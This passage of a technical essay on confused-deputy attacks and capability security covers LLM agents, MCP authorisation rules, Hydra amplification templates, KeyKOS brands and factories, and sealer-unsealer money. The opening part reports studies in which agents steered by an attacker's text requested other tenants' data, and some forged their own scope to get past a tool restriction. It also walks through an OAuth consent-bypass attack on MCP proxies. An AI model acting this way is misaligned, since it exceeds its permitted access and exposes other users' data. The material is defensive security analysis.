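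An agent that passes 300 independent tests without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would make about 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 requests. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work, but an attacker will look for unusual text that causes mistakes.

Baig and colleagues go too far in concluding that the classical remedies fail here, including passing the deputy an unforgeable reference. Capabilities can limit the damage from a mistake, even though they do not make the model better at telling its principals apart. An agent that holds capabilities for projects A and C may well pick the wrong one because a stranger's text mentions C, as in Leslie's example of the table of labels. But if the task concerns only A and the agent receives only a capability for A, it cannot read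 C, whatever the text contains.

Their own remedy depends on much the same idea. They remove the tenant identifier from the tool's arguments, so the model cannot name a tenant in a request, and take the permitted tenants from a signed credential instead. They tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. When the tool accepted a tenant identifier and the researchers supplied a plausible pretext, the models requested an out-of-scope tenant in 26 of 41 trials. In all 26, the server checked the identifier correctly and returned the data.

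Without that argument, no call to the tool could express such a request. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agents got around the tool by forging the scope, which they could rewrite. Baig and colleagues conclude that the scope needs cryptographic protection. Even then, their stated goal is to keep a session within the tenants the user is entitled to, which is the same set as Reachable(p). That goal protects a user with one tenant well, but on its own it still allows a stranger's text to steer a portfolio operator's agent from one property to another.

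The remedy also makes the code easier to review. If each of *n* tools must restrict its own queries on *m* tables, a programmer can forget the restriction in up to *n* × *m* places, and each omission leaks data without raising an error. Baig and colleagues move the restriction into a lower layer. In their stronger version, the database refuses any unrestricted query. In the weaker version, every query must pass through a single application module that adds the restriction. They measured a system that used the weaker version, in which a query that bypassed the module would reach every tenant's data.

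Popular software for building agents leaves such checks to developers. In the audit *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent researcher, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All let a developer choose which tools an agent may call, which the audit calls "capability gating", though it is unrelated to capabilities as references. None checks by default whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model supplied. Unless the developer adds a check, an agent permitted to issue refunds can refund any amount that the payment account allows.

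The audit demonstrated the consequence with a simulated shop, where a tool could change the bank account that received the shop's income. The test supplied a fixed model output that named an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code ran the tool and changed the account. Mellafe Zuvic then put a checking program called ScopeGate between the model and the tool. ScopeGate compared the account with a list that the shop's operator had written, found no match and denied the call.

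ScopeGate's list of allowed values has to come from outside the model, since text that corrupts the model's request could otherwise corrupt the list too. The program blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passes a simple check for amounts that are too large. In the published procedure, the list is set for each tool, and the check doesn't depend on who is calling. If the operator listed both A and B because different employees need them, Alice's request for a ticket in B would still pass. To prevent this, the operator would have to load a separate policy for each user.

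The audit also summarises a companion test of how often models attempt a forbidden action when an attacker's text presents it as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted it in about 60 per cent of trials, and 15 leading models did so in about 19 per cent. The comparison has no confidence interval, and some of the leading models did much worse than their average. Another leading model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted the action, which is encouraging, but it could still fail on text that the test did not include.

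### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP specification uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, which concerns how a user approves an application's access. It arises when a tool server acts as a proxy between many agent applications and another company's service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describe a proxy that identifies itself to that service with one fixed ID, whichever application it is working for. In terms of Alice's ticketing system, the attack goes like this:

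1. Alice connects her usual agent application through the proxy and approves the proxy's access to her tickets. The ticketing company stores a cookie in her browser, which records that she has approved the proxy's ID.
2. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives his own web address as the place to send the result. He then sends Alice a link that starts a login for this application.
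3. Alice clicks the link. The ticketing company finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips the page that would have asked for her consent.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. He exchanges the code for a token and can now use the ticketing system as Alice.

Alice approved the proxy's access on behalf of one application, and the attacker used that approval for another. The ticketing company could not have noticed this because both requests carried the same ID. Only the proxy had information showing that the application was new.

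The specification therefore requires the proxy to keep a record of the applications each user has approved, and to check it before sending her to the ticketing company. For a new application, the proxy must first show its own consent page, which names the application, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result. This address must match the registered one exactly. The proxy must also create a random value for each login, store it only after the user has consented, and reject any reply that doesn't return the same value.

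The attack requires a proxy that lets applications register themselves automatically. The Model Context Protocol deprecated this feature in its revision of 28 July 2026, but the attack still applies to proxies that support it. Before that revision, Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and allowed automatic registration. Of these, 81 connected users to accounts at another service. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6 per cent had a flaw related to registration. These figures cover nine types of flaw, so they do not measure confused deputies alone.

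The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids "token passthrough", in which a tool server forwards the token it receives to another service. In the ticketing example, the server may not send Alice's token to the ticketing system in place of the administrator's, even though Alice's token at least represents her. Every token should have an audience, meaning the service that it was issued for. If services accepted tokens meant for others, an attacker who obtained a token from one service could use it at the rest. The ticketing system might also wrongly assume that the tool server had already checked the token, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong source.

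The agent application must name the intended service when it requests a token. The tool server must reject any token not issued for it. To call the ticketing system, the server must use a separate token from that system's authorisation server.

The separate token can represent Alice. If she approves the tool server's access to her own ticketing account, the server can obtain a token that covers only project A, and the request for B-17 will fail. But the rule against passthrough doesn't require such a narrow token. The administrator token is also separate, so a server that uses it for everybody obeys the rule. The same document requires servers to take "all necessary steps" to keep data from unauthorised parties. The ticketing server clearly breaks that requirement, but developers have to work out which steps are necessary. Huang and colleagues also blame developers' implementations, while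 noting that MCP does not specify whose calls a stored authorisation should cover. Neither the consent rule nor the passthrough rule stops an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's text, because the agent's tokens are valid and its user has approved them.

MCP also differs from capability systems in how it treats references. A server that needs to keep state between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the agent a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. Under the specification, a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of who is calling. It should store each handle with the user's identity, taken from her verified token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. This is sensible because the handle passes through the model's context, where other text could induce the agent to reveal it. A handle therefore only designates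 an object, as a file name did at Tymshare, and the server must find the authority to use that object elsewhere.

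## Hydra: templates that add rights during a procedure call

Unlike an MCP handle, a Hydra capability carries rights, but an ordinary user's capability has too few to open the object. When the user passes the capability to the type manager in a procedure call, the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, adds the missing rights specified by an amplification template.

### What the type manager holds back

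Every Hydra object has a data part, which is a block of ordinary storage, and a capability list, which contains capabilities for other objects. Because all objects share this structure, the kernel can offer the same operations for all of them. A program can read, write or append to an object's data part. It can load a capability from the object's list, store one there, append one or delete one. It can also copy or destroy the whole object. Each of these nine operations requires its own right.

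Hydra records the rights in a capability as 24 bits, one for each right. Sixteen are generic rights, which mean the same thing for every object. The other eight are type-specific rights, whose meaning the type manager decides. The kernel can test for rights or remove them by comparing bits, without knowing what the type-specific ones stand for. Cohen and Jefferson insist that a program with a right must always be able to do at least as much as it could without it. A user who clears a bit before sharing a capability can therefore be sure that clearing it doesn't accidentally grant anything.

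Before a type manager hands out a capability for a new object, it clears the generic rights that would give access to the object's contents, such as the rights to read the data part or load a capability from the list. The type-specific rights that remain determine which of the manager's procedures will accept the capability. Hydra clears rights in this way where other systems use sealing. A program needs a template to restore a cleared right.

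### The template and the call

An amplification template has three fields. The first gives a type of object, such as a file. The second lists the rights that a caller's capability must include, and the third lists the new rights that the procedure will receive. The template holds a place for an argument in the procedure's capability list and does not refer to any particular object.

A call proceeds as follows:

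1. The caller names the procedure and its arguments. With each argument she can supply a mask, which clears rights in the copy that the procedure will receive.
2. The kernel creates a fresh environment for the procedure and copies the procedure's own capabilities into it. Apart from the arguments, nothing from the caller's environment is available there.
3. For each template, the kernel takes the next argument and compares its type with the template's type.
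4. The kernel checks that the argument includes all the required rights.
5. If both checks succeed, the kernel fills the slot with a capability for the same object, carrying the template's new rights. If any argument fails a check, the kernel destroys the environment and the call fails.
6. The procedure runs. When it returns, the kernel erases the environment, including the stronger capability.

If *a* stands for the argument's rights after masking and *q* for the required rights, both written as strings of bits, the check in step 4 is:

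a AND q = q

The caller's own capability never changes. The new rights replace the old ones, so a template can also take rights away, as *The Hydra System* points out. A procedure that only needs to check an argument uses a parameter template, which has no field for new rights.

### Appending to a Datafile

Cohen and Jefferson illustrate the call with a type of file called a Datafile. Its capability list points to smaller objects, called Data objects, which contain the file's text. A user who wants to add a line to a Datafile puts the line in a new Data object and passes both objects to a procedure called Datafile-Append.

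The procedure's creator has put three entries in its capability list: a capability for the page of memory that contains its code, a parameter template for the Data object, and an amplification template for the Datafile. The amplification template requires the second type-specific right, which makes that bit the "append right" for Datafiles. The new rights are those that the procedure needs to work on the inside of a Datafile. Suppose that these are the rights to read and write the data part and to load capabilities from the list. The call then changes the rights like this:

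| Capability for | Rights in the user's environment | Rights in the procedure's environment |
|---|---|---|
| The Datafile | Append | Read data, write data, load capabilities |
| The Data object with the new line | Read data | Read data |
| The procedure's code | No capability | The procedure's own |

The procedure can now load the capability for the last Data object in the file, add the new line there, and update the file's length in the data part. The user could not have done any of this directly. If her capability had lacked the append right, the call would have failed in step 4, before any of the procedure's code ran.

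Hydra's kernel checks what the caller's capability allows before it adds any rights. Tymshare's compiler had no equivalent of step 4, because its license did not depend on the customer's rights.

### The designers' defence of amplification

Hydra's designers wanted the call to protect two parties who distrust each other. The procedure's author needs to know that callers cannot reach the procedure's private data, and the caller needs to know that the procedure can touch only what she passes to it, and only in ways that her capabilities allow. Amplification weakens the caller's protection, because a procedure with a template may receive rights that she withheld or never had. Cohen and Jefferson admit this exception but, for two reasons, do not consider it a breach of security.

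One reason is that a template adds rights only to objects that the caller passed. This limit would have protected the billing file at Tymshare, because a Hydra procedure with a template for files cannot use that template to access the billing file unless somebody passes a capability for it.

The limit is looser than it sounds, because if the new rights include loading capabilities from the object's list, the procedure can also reach the objects on that list. Suppose a user passes a directory containing 200 files. She could not load the files' capabilities herself, but the directory procedure can load all 200, each with whatever rights the directory stores for it. Cohen and Jefferson describe the exposed objects as those "reachable through the parameters", and for a directory these could include most of what the user owns.

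Their other reason is that any procedure with an amplification template counts as part of the type manager. A user who keeps her work in Datafiles has already chosen to trust the Datafile procedures, and if she does not trust them, she probably should not use Datafiles. Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981) repeat this argument more cautiously in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, a book by three of the system's designers, writing that users must trust such procedures "to some degree".

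The user can learn from this argument whom she must trust, but not whether they deserve it. The argument is also nearly true by definition, since a procedure becomes part of the type manager by receiving a template, whether or not the user knows about it. Still, it is useful to a reviewer, who can identify the procedures that need reading by checking which ones hold templates.

Cohen and Jefferson then test both arguments with a story. A user needs a listing of a Datafile that took her a long time to build. Just before she calls Datafile-List, she hears that a bug in the procedure might fill the file with zeros. She cannot wait for a repair. She would have to call Datafile-Copy to copy the file first, and that procedure may have the same bug. Clearing the rights to write to the file would not help either, because the template can restore them.

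The bug can damage only what she passes, as Cohen and Jefferson promise, but she is passing the file she wants to save. Trusting the type manager doesn't protect her either, because honest programmers can make mistakes. Unlike at Tymshare, the procedure here may harm the caller's own file.

Cohen and Jefferson accept that a type manager may fail because of malice or faulty hardware or software. Their two arguments show that amplification does not affect a user's unrelated objects, but they needed another mechanism to protect the object she passes to the manager.

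### Rights that amplification cannot restore

That mechanism is a generic right called the modify right. Every kernel operation that changes an object requires it as well as the right for the specific operation. For example, a program needs both the modify right and the right to write data in order to write to a data part.

Amplification cannot restore the modify right once the caller has cleared it. If *m* is 1 for a capability or template that includes the right and 0 for one that does not, then:

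m(new capability) = m(argument) AND m(template)

The user in the story can therefore clear the modify right when she calls Datafile-List. Suppose that its template includes every right that the procedure might want:

| Right | Her argument | The template's new rights | What Datafile-List receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load capabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write data | No | Yes | Yes, but it cannot use it |
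| Modify | No | Yes | No |

The procedure can still read the file and print it, but the kernel refuses every attempt to change it.

The text is in the Data objects, so protecting the Datafile alone would not be enough. When a program loads a capability through another capability that lacks the modify right, the kernel also clears that right in the loaded copy. In the actual system a companion right controls this, but Cohen and Jefferson treat it and the modify right as one for simplicity. The Data objects are therefore safe even if the user does not know that they exist. But if Datafile-List already has its own capability for the same Datafile, with the modify right, it can use that capability instead.

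The rule can also hinder honest procedures. Datafile-List might work faster on later calls if it compacted the file before listing it, but without the modify right it can compact only a copy. Wulf and colleagues give the example of a file system that records when somebody last read each file, so even reading requires a change. A programmer whose procedure needs the modify right can include it among the template's required rights. The call then fails if the caller withholds it. If Datafile-List had such a template, the user in the story would have to choose between risking her file and going without the listing.

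The modify right, too, allows wrong changes as well as correct ones. Datafile-Append needs it because adding a line changes the file. If Datafile-Append had the bug that erased files, a user could protect her file only by not calling the procedure.

A parallel rule controls whether a procedure can keep a capability after the call. A program can store a capability in an object only if that capability includes the environment right. As with the modify right, an amplified capability includes the environment right only if both the argument and the template do. Without this rule, a procedure could store a copy of the stronger capability in an object that outlasts the call, and another user could use it to alter the file months later, even if the procedure's environment had been erased.

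If the caller clears the environment right, the procedure can use the capability and pass it to other procedures, but none of them can store it. The kernel erases each call's copy when the call returns. Information can still spread, because the procedure can copy the file's contents into a new object and share that object.

Cohen and Jefferson also use the environment right against a subtler attack. A procedure called Datafile-Init fills a new Datafile with its first Data object. A dishonest version could insert a Data object that it already shares with another user, who could later modify it. To prevent this, the caller clears the environment right in the capability she uses to call the procedure. The kernel then clears that right in all the procedure's own capabilities, so the procedure cannot store them in her file. She must also clear the modify right in the capability she uses for the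 call. Otherwise, the procedure could create a new Data object for her file and store a second capability for it where the other user could find it.

### Who can make a template

Hydra represents each type with a type object. To make a template for Datafiles, a program must present a capability for the Datafile type object, and this capability must include a type-specific right to make templates. The kernel enforces both conditions.

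A program can copy a template from one capability list to another, much as it can copy a capability. Templates can also be used outside a procedure call. Wulf and colleagues describe a kernel operation called Merge, which applies a template directly to a capability. A user who obtained the template from Datafile-Append could use Merge to open any Datafile for which she has the append right. Cohen and Jefferson write only that they expect type managers never to make amplification templates generally available.

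The limits on amplification therefore rest partly on the kernel and partly on the type manager's good conduct:

| Limit | What upholds it |
|---|---|
| Only a program with a suitable capability for the type object can make a template | The kernel |
| A template works only on its own type, and only if the argument includes the required rights | The kernel |
| Amplification cannot restore the modify or environment right | The kernel |
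| The type manager keeps its amplification templates private | Expected practice |
| The required rights match what each procedure does | The programmer's care |
| The procedure uses its new rights only as its description promises | Trust in the type manager |

A leaked template could also let someone keep access that another user had revoked. Hydra's designers planned to let a user share a capability for an alias, an intermediate link to the object, and later break the link so that the shared capability stopped working. But if she broke it while a type manager was halfway through a change, the object might be left in an inconsistent state. Cohen and Jefferson therefore made amplification produce a capability for the object itself, not for the alias, so that the procedure could finish.

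With a leaked template, the other user could also amplify his own capability before she broke the link and keep the result, so her revocation would have no effect on him. Cohen and Jefferson recognise this danger and say only that they do not expect a type manager to behave so badly. The aliases were still unfinished when they wrote.

Wulf and colleagues show how a designer might review these limits. They build a small type called a Box, which holds a single capability and has one procedure for depositing a capability and another for withdrawing it. They ask whether a user could open a Box without these procedures. She could if she were able to create a Box with full rights or obtain an amplification template.

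The designers let users create Boxes, but the creation template omits the rights needed to open them. Amplification templates are harder to account for, because anyone with a capability for the Box type object could make a new one or take an existing one from the procedures stored in that object. When the type is created, only its builder receives such a capability. If the builder keeps it in a private catalogue, the security of every Box depends on the procedures that manage catalogues, so the reviewer would have to check those too, even though none of their code mentions Boxes. Wulf and colleagues also suggest placing the capability inside a procedure that checks who is asking for it.

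The Box procedures also show how easily a programmer can take away the caller's protections. Both templates require the modify right, the environment right and a third right that amplification cannot restore, so a user who withholds any of them cannot deposit or withdraw anything.

### What calls cost and how people used them

Cohen and Jefferson thought that even a square-root routine should ideally run in its own environment, with as few rights as possible. But Hydra ran on minicomputers whose hardware did not support capabilities, so the kernel had to build each environment and check each argument in software. According to *The Hydra System*, a call that moved to a new environment took more than 35 milliseconds, so 1,000 such calls would take more than 35 seconds.

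Users responded by packaging fewer and larger procedures. They put a routine in a Hydra procedure only when its caller or its author needed protection, or when the routine was so large, like a whole compiler, that the overhead of the call hardly mattered. In one file system, users did ordinary reading and writing by sending messages to a separate process, which avoided the calls.

This weakened the protection Hydra's designers had intended. A large procedure keeps its amplified capability while much more code runs, so a mistake anywhere in that code can cause the new rights to be misused. A reviewer also has more code to read for each template. *The Hydra System* concludes that the overhead encouraged a programming style contrary to the one the designers wanted.

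Wulf and colleagues report that people at Carnegie-Mellon regularly used rights checks and amplification, mainly to keep their programs well organised. Few users in this research setting wanted strict security. Careful programmers tried to write procedures that worked without the modify or environment right. Users seldom tried the more advanced protections, and mostly did so as experiments. This is good evidence that programmers could build new types with amplification, but little evidence of how well the system would have resisted a determined attacker.

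The special rights were also too blunt for some purposes. A user might want a program to edit the files listed in a directory but leave the directory itself unchanged. Clearing the modify right on the directory does not work, because the program then loses the right to modify the files as well. Without the environment right, a procedure cannot store a capability even in an object that nobody else can reach. Wulf and colleagues decided that the environment right was probably not worth the trouble. *The Hydra System* adds that callers often could not tell how clearing a special right would affect a procedure.

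The designers meant the template's third field to give each procedure only the new rights it needed. In practice, programmers gave most procedures in type managers all rights, because this was easier than working out which ones were necessary. Wulf and colleagues doubt that this "over-amplification" did any harm, since users had to trust the type manager anyway. In a future system they would probably drop the field and grant all rights automatically, as StarOS did. They also think one right could have replaced the seven that control access to an object's data part and capability list. *The Hydra System* likewise favours giving type managers full access to their own objects.

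The bug in Datafile-List is a reason to keep the field. The procedure only lists files, so its programmer could have left the modify right out of the template's new rights. Under the rule for that right, the procedure could not then have used the template to change any caller's file, even if the caller did not know about the bug. A reviewer could have confirmed this from the template without reading the procedure's code. If every template grants all rights, the reviewer must read the code, and each user must remember to clear the modify right.

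## KeyKOS: brands that let a creator reopen what it made

A KeyKOS program gains rights without templates, going in one step from being able to send an object messages to having complete control of it. This step depends on a mark, called a brand, that the object's creator left inside the object. Tymshare began developing KeyKOS in 1975, and Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (1992) that the system ran production applications from 1983.

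### What a key to a domain allows

A KeyKOS program can cause an action only by invoking a key it holds, and it must specify which key. Each program runs in a domain, which contains the program's memory and registers, sixteen general slots for keys the program can use, and some special slots that the system needs. One special slot holds the brand, and another holds a key to the domain's keeper, a program that the kernel calls when the domain hits an error such as division by zero. The kernel stores all these slots in blocks called nodes, and a root node links the parts of each domain.

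As Hardy (1990), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, explains, different keys can give different authority over the same domain:

| Key | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Start key | Send the domain a message, which the domain's program interprets |
| Domain service key | Read and replace the domain's keys, memory and registers |
| Node key for the root node | Read and replace anything in the root node, including the brand |

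A start key does not let its holder read the domain's program. The key is usually enough anyway, because a KeyKOS object's own program operates on its data. If Nora's purse were a domain, its program would keep the balance, and she could use a start key to ask for a payment. In Hydra, the purse would be passive storage that a separate procedure had to open. KeyKOS needs amplification when somebody must access a domain's internals without the help of its program, for example because the program has failed.

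### How a creator reopens a domain

The kernel provides an object called the domain tool, which has two functions. Given a node key for a domain's root node, it returns the service key. Given a start key for a domain and a second key that matches the domain's brand, it returns the node key. Hardy calls the domain tool the system's primitive rights amplification mechanism. If *s* is a start key for domain *d*, and *b* is the second key, then:

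tool(s, b) = the node key for d, if b matches the brand of d; otherwise nothing

Domain creators, which build domains on request, hold the domain tool, but ordinary programs do not. *Computer security system*, the patent on the design, describes the steps. A creator gets three nodes from a space bank, a program that manages storage, and links them into a domain. It puts its own brand, which differs from every other creator's, in the root node. It then uses the tool to obtain a service key and returns that key to whoever asked for the domain. The new owner installs a program and gives start keys to its intended users.

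Suppose that creator A built domain X, that creator B built some other domains, and that Nora holds a start key for X.

| What Nora does with her start key | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends X a message | X's program receives the message and determines the response |
| Passes the key to A and asks for the service key | A's brand matches the one in X, so A obtains the service key and returns it to her |
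| Passes the key to B and asks for the service key | B's brand does not match, so B cannot obtain the service key and refuses |

B must refuse because creators are easy to get. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) says that each user may have one or more. If any creator could open any domain, Nora could get a creator of her own and take over every domain she had a start key for, including the system's shared services.

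Nora never handles the tool or the brand. She needs both a start key for X and a key that lets her call A, much as someone with a sealed box also needs the matching unsealer. The patent calls this a two-key system.

The two keys can belong to people who distrust each other. Suppose X runs a program that Nora got from a software author. The author may call A but has no start key for X, so he cannot see her data. Nora has the start key but may not call A, so she cannot copy his program. If the program fails, she can give him her start key, and he can then obtain the service key and look for the fault. Rajunas and colleagues describe this as mutual consent. The consent is broad, though, because the service key exposes everything in X, and A cannot revoke the key after the repair.

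A creator always returns complete control, whereas a Hydra template can grant less. A KeyKOS start key carries one byte that lets a domain's program tell its clients apart, and a shop could use this byte to mark the deposit-only keys it gives customers. But as the patent describes it, the creator checks the brand and the kind of key, not this byte. A manager that is allowed to call the creator could therefore open the shop's purse with a customer's key.

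The creator rejects one kind of key, the restart key. When a domain runs out of processor time, the kernel gives a key for restarting the domain to the program that manages the domain's time. According to the patent, if creators accepted restart keys, these programs could gain unwanted access to domains.

### Who could open the domain

A reviewer who wants to know who can open X could start with the domain tool. Hardy writes that only domain creators hold it, but in the patent, the program that builds them, called the domain creator creator, holds it too. Since this one program makes all the creators, the reviewer should not have to read a new creator program for every user.

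Hardy writes that "presumably only the creator of the domain has the brand". The kernel checks that the brands match, but not how the caller got the matching key. The guarantee therefore depends on the domain creator creator giving each brand to only one creator, and on that creator never passing it on. A leaked brand would do little harm by itself, because whoever obtained it would also need the domain tool.

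Calls to the creator are harder to control. A returns the service key to any caller that presents a start key for one of its domains. KeyKOS programs can freely copy their keys and send them in messages, so a key for calling A may spread widely. The factories described below put such a key in each domain they build. If Nora runs two domains from the same factory and passes one of them a start key for the other, the first can open the second.

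| What an outsider holds | Can the outsider open X? |
|---|---|
| A start key for X | No |
| A start key for X and A's brand | No |
| A start key for X and a key for calling A | Yes |
| A start key for X, A's brand and the domain tool | Yes |
| A node key for X's root node | Yes, without a start key or a brand |

The last row concerns the space banks. A bank that kept a copy of a node key after giving out the node could open any domain that a creator later built on it. KeyKOS therefore relies on official banks to give out each node only once. Even a bank that keeps no copies could open these domains, because it holds keys to whole ranges of nodes and can obtain a key for any node in a range.

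Keepers instead gain access through the kernel, which gives X's keeper the service key when X hits an error so that the keeper can repair the domain. Rajunas and colleagues count this as rights amplification too. A reviewer who looked only for the domain tool and the brands would miss the banks and the keepers.

Rajunas and colleagues estimate that a security policy depends on 25,000 lines of code in the kernel and another 25,000 in domains, including the official space bank and the domain creator creator. That is a lot of code to read, but the amount does not grow as users add programs. Who holds which keys has to be checked separately, because it changes as programs run. Rajunas and colleagues planned a database to record these connections and their history, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

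### How a factory checks a program's keys

A brand can keep outsiders from opening a domain, but the program inside could still send out its user's data. Suppose a stranger offers Nora a spelling checker, and she wants to use it on a private letter. KeyKOS lets her find out which keys the checker would start with before she runs it. The stranger must supply the checker through a factory, a trusted program that builds domains from parts that an author has installed. The patent describes the procedure:

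1. The author puts his program into a new factory, together with any keys that the program will need.
2. The factory sorts these keys. A sensory key lets its holder read something but never write or send anything. A key to another factory brings that factory's holes with it. The factory treats any other key, including an ordinary start key, as a hole.
3. The author seals the factory and can no longer add holes.
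4. Nora asks the factory whether it has any holes other than those she accepts.
5. If she is satisfied with the answer, she has the factory build a checker from storage and processor time that she supplies.

Nora specifies the holes she accepts by pointing to a reference factory, REF, that contains them. If H(F) is the set of holes in factory F, then:

H(F) = F's own holes ∪ H(G) for every factory G whose key F contains

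F passes if H(F) ⊆ H(REF)

An author can also list a key to another factory as a hole in itself, which helps when users trust that factory more than the things its holes lead to.

Suppose the author's factory contains a read-only dictionary and a start key for the operator's usage counter, "tally". The dictionary is harmless, so H(F) contains only the key for "tally". The factory fails the check against an empty reference factory, but it passes if the operator supplies one that contains the same key. Nora must then trust the counter's program, because the checker could send it her letter instead of a count. The check also exposes the key in an example from Rajunas and colleagues, in which a dishonest author includes a key to his own space bank so that his program can copy the user's data into his storage.

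This check doesn't require reading the checker's program, so, like Miller's bound from topology, it may reject an honest program. In EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, the equivalent of a factory is a constructor. Shapiro (2005) reports in *The EROS Constructor* that a constructor can perform this check in a fixed amount of time.

The check also protects Nora from the author's access to the creator. He may call the creator that built her checker, and the checker starts with a service key for its own domain. If the checker could send him that key, or just a start key, he could read her letter. A checker with no holes has no way to send him either key.

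But all this depends on the factory being genuine, since a fake one could return any answer. KeyKOS verifies this with brands too. A single creator builds all the factories, so Nora's own factory can call that creator to check whether the stranger's factory has the right brand. In the patent, the function that confirms a brand also returns the service key. A factory that called it only to check a brand would get complete control of the other factory, so the reviewer must count the factory program among the code that can open factories.

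Shapiro traces the equivalent chain of trust in EROS to its origin. The user checks a constructor by asking the metaconstructor, the program that builds constructors. The key to the metaconstructor comes from the software that sets up the user's account. An attacker could defeat the check by tricking the user's software into accepting a false metaconstructor and a fake constructor together. Shapiro thinks this would be hard unless the user's command shell were badly designed.

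Even a genuine factory can certify only the keys that a program starts with. Shapiro says, in a reply quoted in Brunswick's *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* (2005), that the constructor's test "establishes an initial condition". If Nora later gives the checker a key to her mailbox, the checker can mail her letter to the author. A program with no key to the outside might still signal to an accomplice, for instance by keeping a shared service busy at certain moments while the accomplice measures the delays. Rajunas and colleagues concede that such channels exist and expect other activity on the machine to obscure them, but give no measurements.

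### Keys that bypass the brand and the factory

The factory's check covers only keys that lead out of Nora's checker, not a powerful key held elsewhere that lets somebody look in. KeyKOS has such a key, for a kernel object called Peek, which displays the machine's real storage. A factory that contained Peek would have to list it as a hole, because Peek is not among the keys that Hardy classes as sensory. But if the author already holds Peek outside the factory, he can read Nora's letter in memory while the checker works on it, even if he has no start key for the checker and it has no key to him. The factory would still correctly report that it had no holes.

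A program that holds Peek must be an exception to the patent's claim that a program without a key to a domain, or to one of its parts, cannot tell that the domain exists. Hardy describes Peek as very powerful and says that only domains used for system debugging hold it. As with the brands, security depends on who holds it, but a leak would be worse because Peek works alone and on every domain.

Peek threatens secrecy more than control. Its holder might see the bits that represent a brand or a service key, but could not turn them into a working key, because only the kernel can make keys. Keys to ranges of nodes threaten both secrecy and control, since their holder can change a domain as well as read it. A reviewer would have to find every program that holds either kind of key before relying on a factory's answer.

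## Sealer-unsealer pairs: two references that together open an object

KeyKOS protects whole running programs, and its brands work only with the kernel's help. A programming language can offer a similar two-part lock for single values with a pair of procedures. *Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) described such a pair and called the procedures Seal and Unseal. Writers on capabilities now usually call them a sealer and an unsealer.

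### Morris's seals

A program gets a new pair by calling a procedure that anyone may use:

```
seal, unseal := createSeal()

box := seal(x)          box reveals nothing about x
unseal(box)             returns x
unseal(anything else)   stops with an error
```

"Anything else" includes a box that another pair's sealer made. To get *x*, a program needs both the box and the matching unsealer. A program that has only the box can store it or pass it on, but any attempt to look inside causes an error.

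Morris wanted a programmer to be able to prove that a piece of code works by reading that piece alone, whatever programs other people put around it. His example is a set of procedures that represent an interval as two numbers, with the smaller one first. If a user could pass the plain pair (5, 2) to the procedure that returns the upper end, it would wrongly return 2. The procedures could check every argument, but checking can take longer than the work itself. Finding an item in a sorted list of 1,000 takes about 10 comparisons, while checking that the list is sorted takes 999.

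Seals make the check unnecessary because the unsealer returns only what was earlier passed to the sealer. If only the interval procedures can use the sealer, and they seal only pairs in the right order, every pair the unsealer returns is in the right order. The addition procedure can safely seal its result because the sum of two pairs in the right order is always in the right order. For example, adding (2, 5) and (1, 3) gives (3, 8).

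Morris calls this guarantee authentication, and it depends on keeping the sealer private. His other guarantee, limited access, depends on keeping the unsealer private. A programmer can choose to provide just one of the two. If she publishes only the unsealer, anyone can read the contents and be sure they came from her. If she publishes only the sealer, anyone can leave her a value that only she can unseal, but she can't assume anything about the value.

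### A payment from purse X to purse Y

Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, used a sealer-unsealer pair to build electronic money in about 25 lines of E, a language in which every reference to an object is a capability. Each currency has a mint, which creates its purses. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```
makeMint():
 1    seal, unseal := createSeal()
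 2    makePurse(balance):
 3        decr(amount):
 4            require 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance
 5            balance := balance − amount
 6        purse.getBalance():  return balance
 7        purse.getDecr():     return seal(decr)
 8        purse.deposit(amount, source):
 9            box  := source.getDecr()
10            take := unseal(box)
11            take(amount)
12            balance := balance + amount
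```

Each purse has its own balance and its own procedure, *decr* (short for "decrement"), which lowers that balance. Nobody outside can call *decr* directly, because the purse gives it out only in a sealed box. All purses of one currency share the pair from line 1. The full version also has an operation, "sprout", that makes an empty purse of the same currency.

Suppose purse X holds 100 and purse Y holds 20, and someone with references to both asks Y to deposit 30 from X.

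| Line | What happens | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Y's code asks X for its *decr* and receives a sealed box | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | Y's code opens the box and now has X's *decr* | 100 | 20 |
| 11, then 4 and 5 | *decr* confirms that 30 lies between 0 and 100, then subtracts it | 70 | 20 |
| 12 | Y's code adds 30 to its own balance | 70 | 50 |

The two purses together hold 120 before and after the deposit. If the request had been for 130, line 4 would have stopped it and left both balances unchanged.

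Now suppose the source is Z, a purse with 500 in another currency. Z's mint made its own pair, so Z's box doesn't match the unsealer in Y's code. Line 10 stops with an error, and Y still holds 20.

A forger could instead write an object that looks like a purse and reports a balance of a million. Y's code never checks the source's balance, so the false balance has no effect. The forged object must still return a box when Y requests one. If it returns a procedure of the forger's own, or a box from the forger's own pair, line 10 fails again. If it passes the request on to X and returns X's genuine box, the deposit succeeds, but it takes real money out of X, and the forger needs a reference to X to do this.

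This last case also shows that a box is not safe to give away. Anyone with X's box can write an object that returns the box from *getDecr*, and then deposit everything in X into her own purse. She never gets *decr*, but the mint's code opens the box for her.

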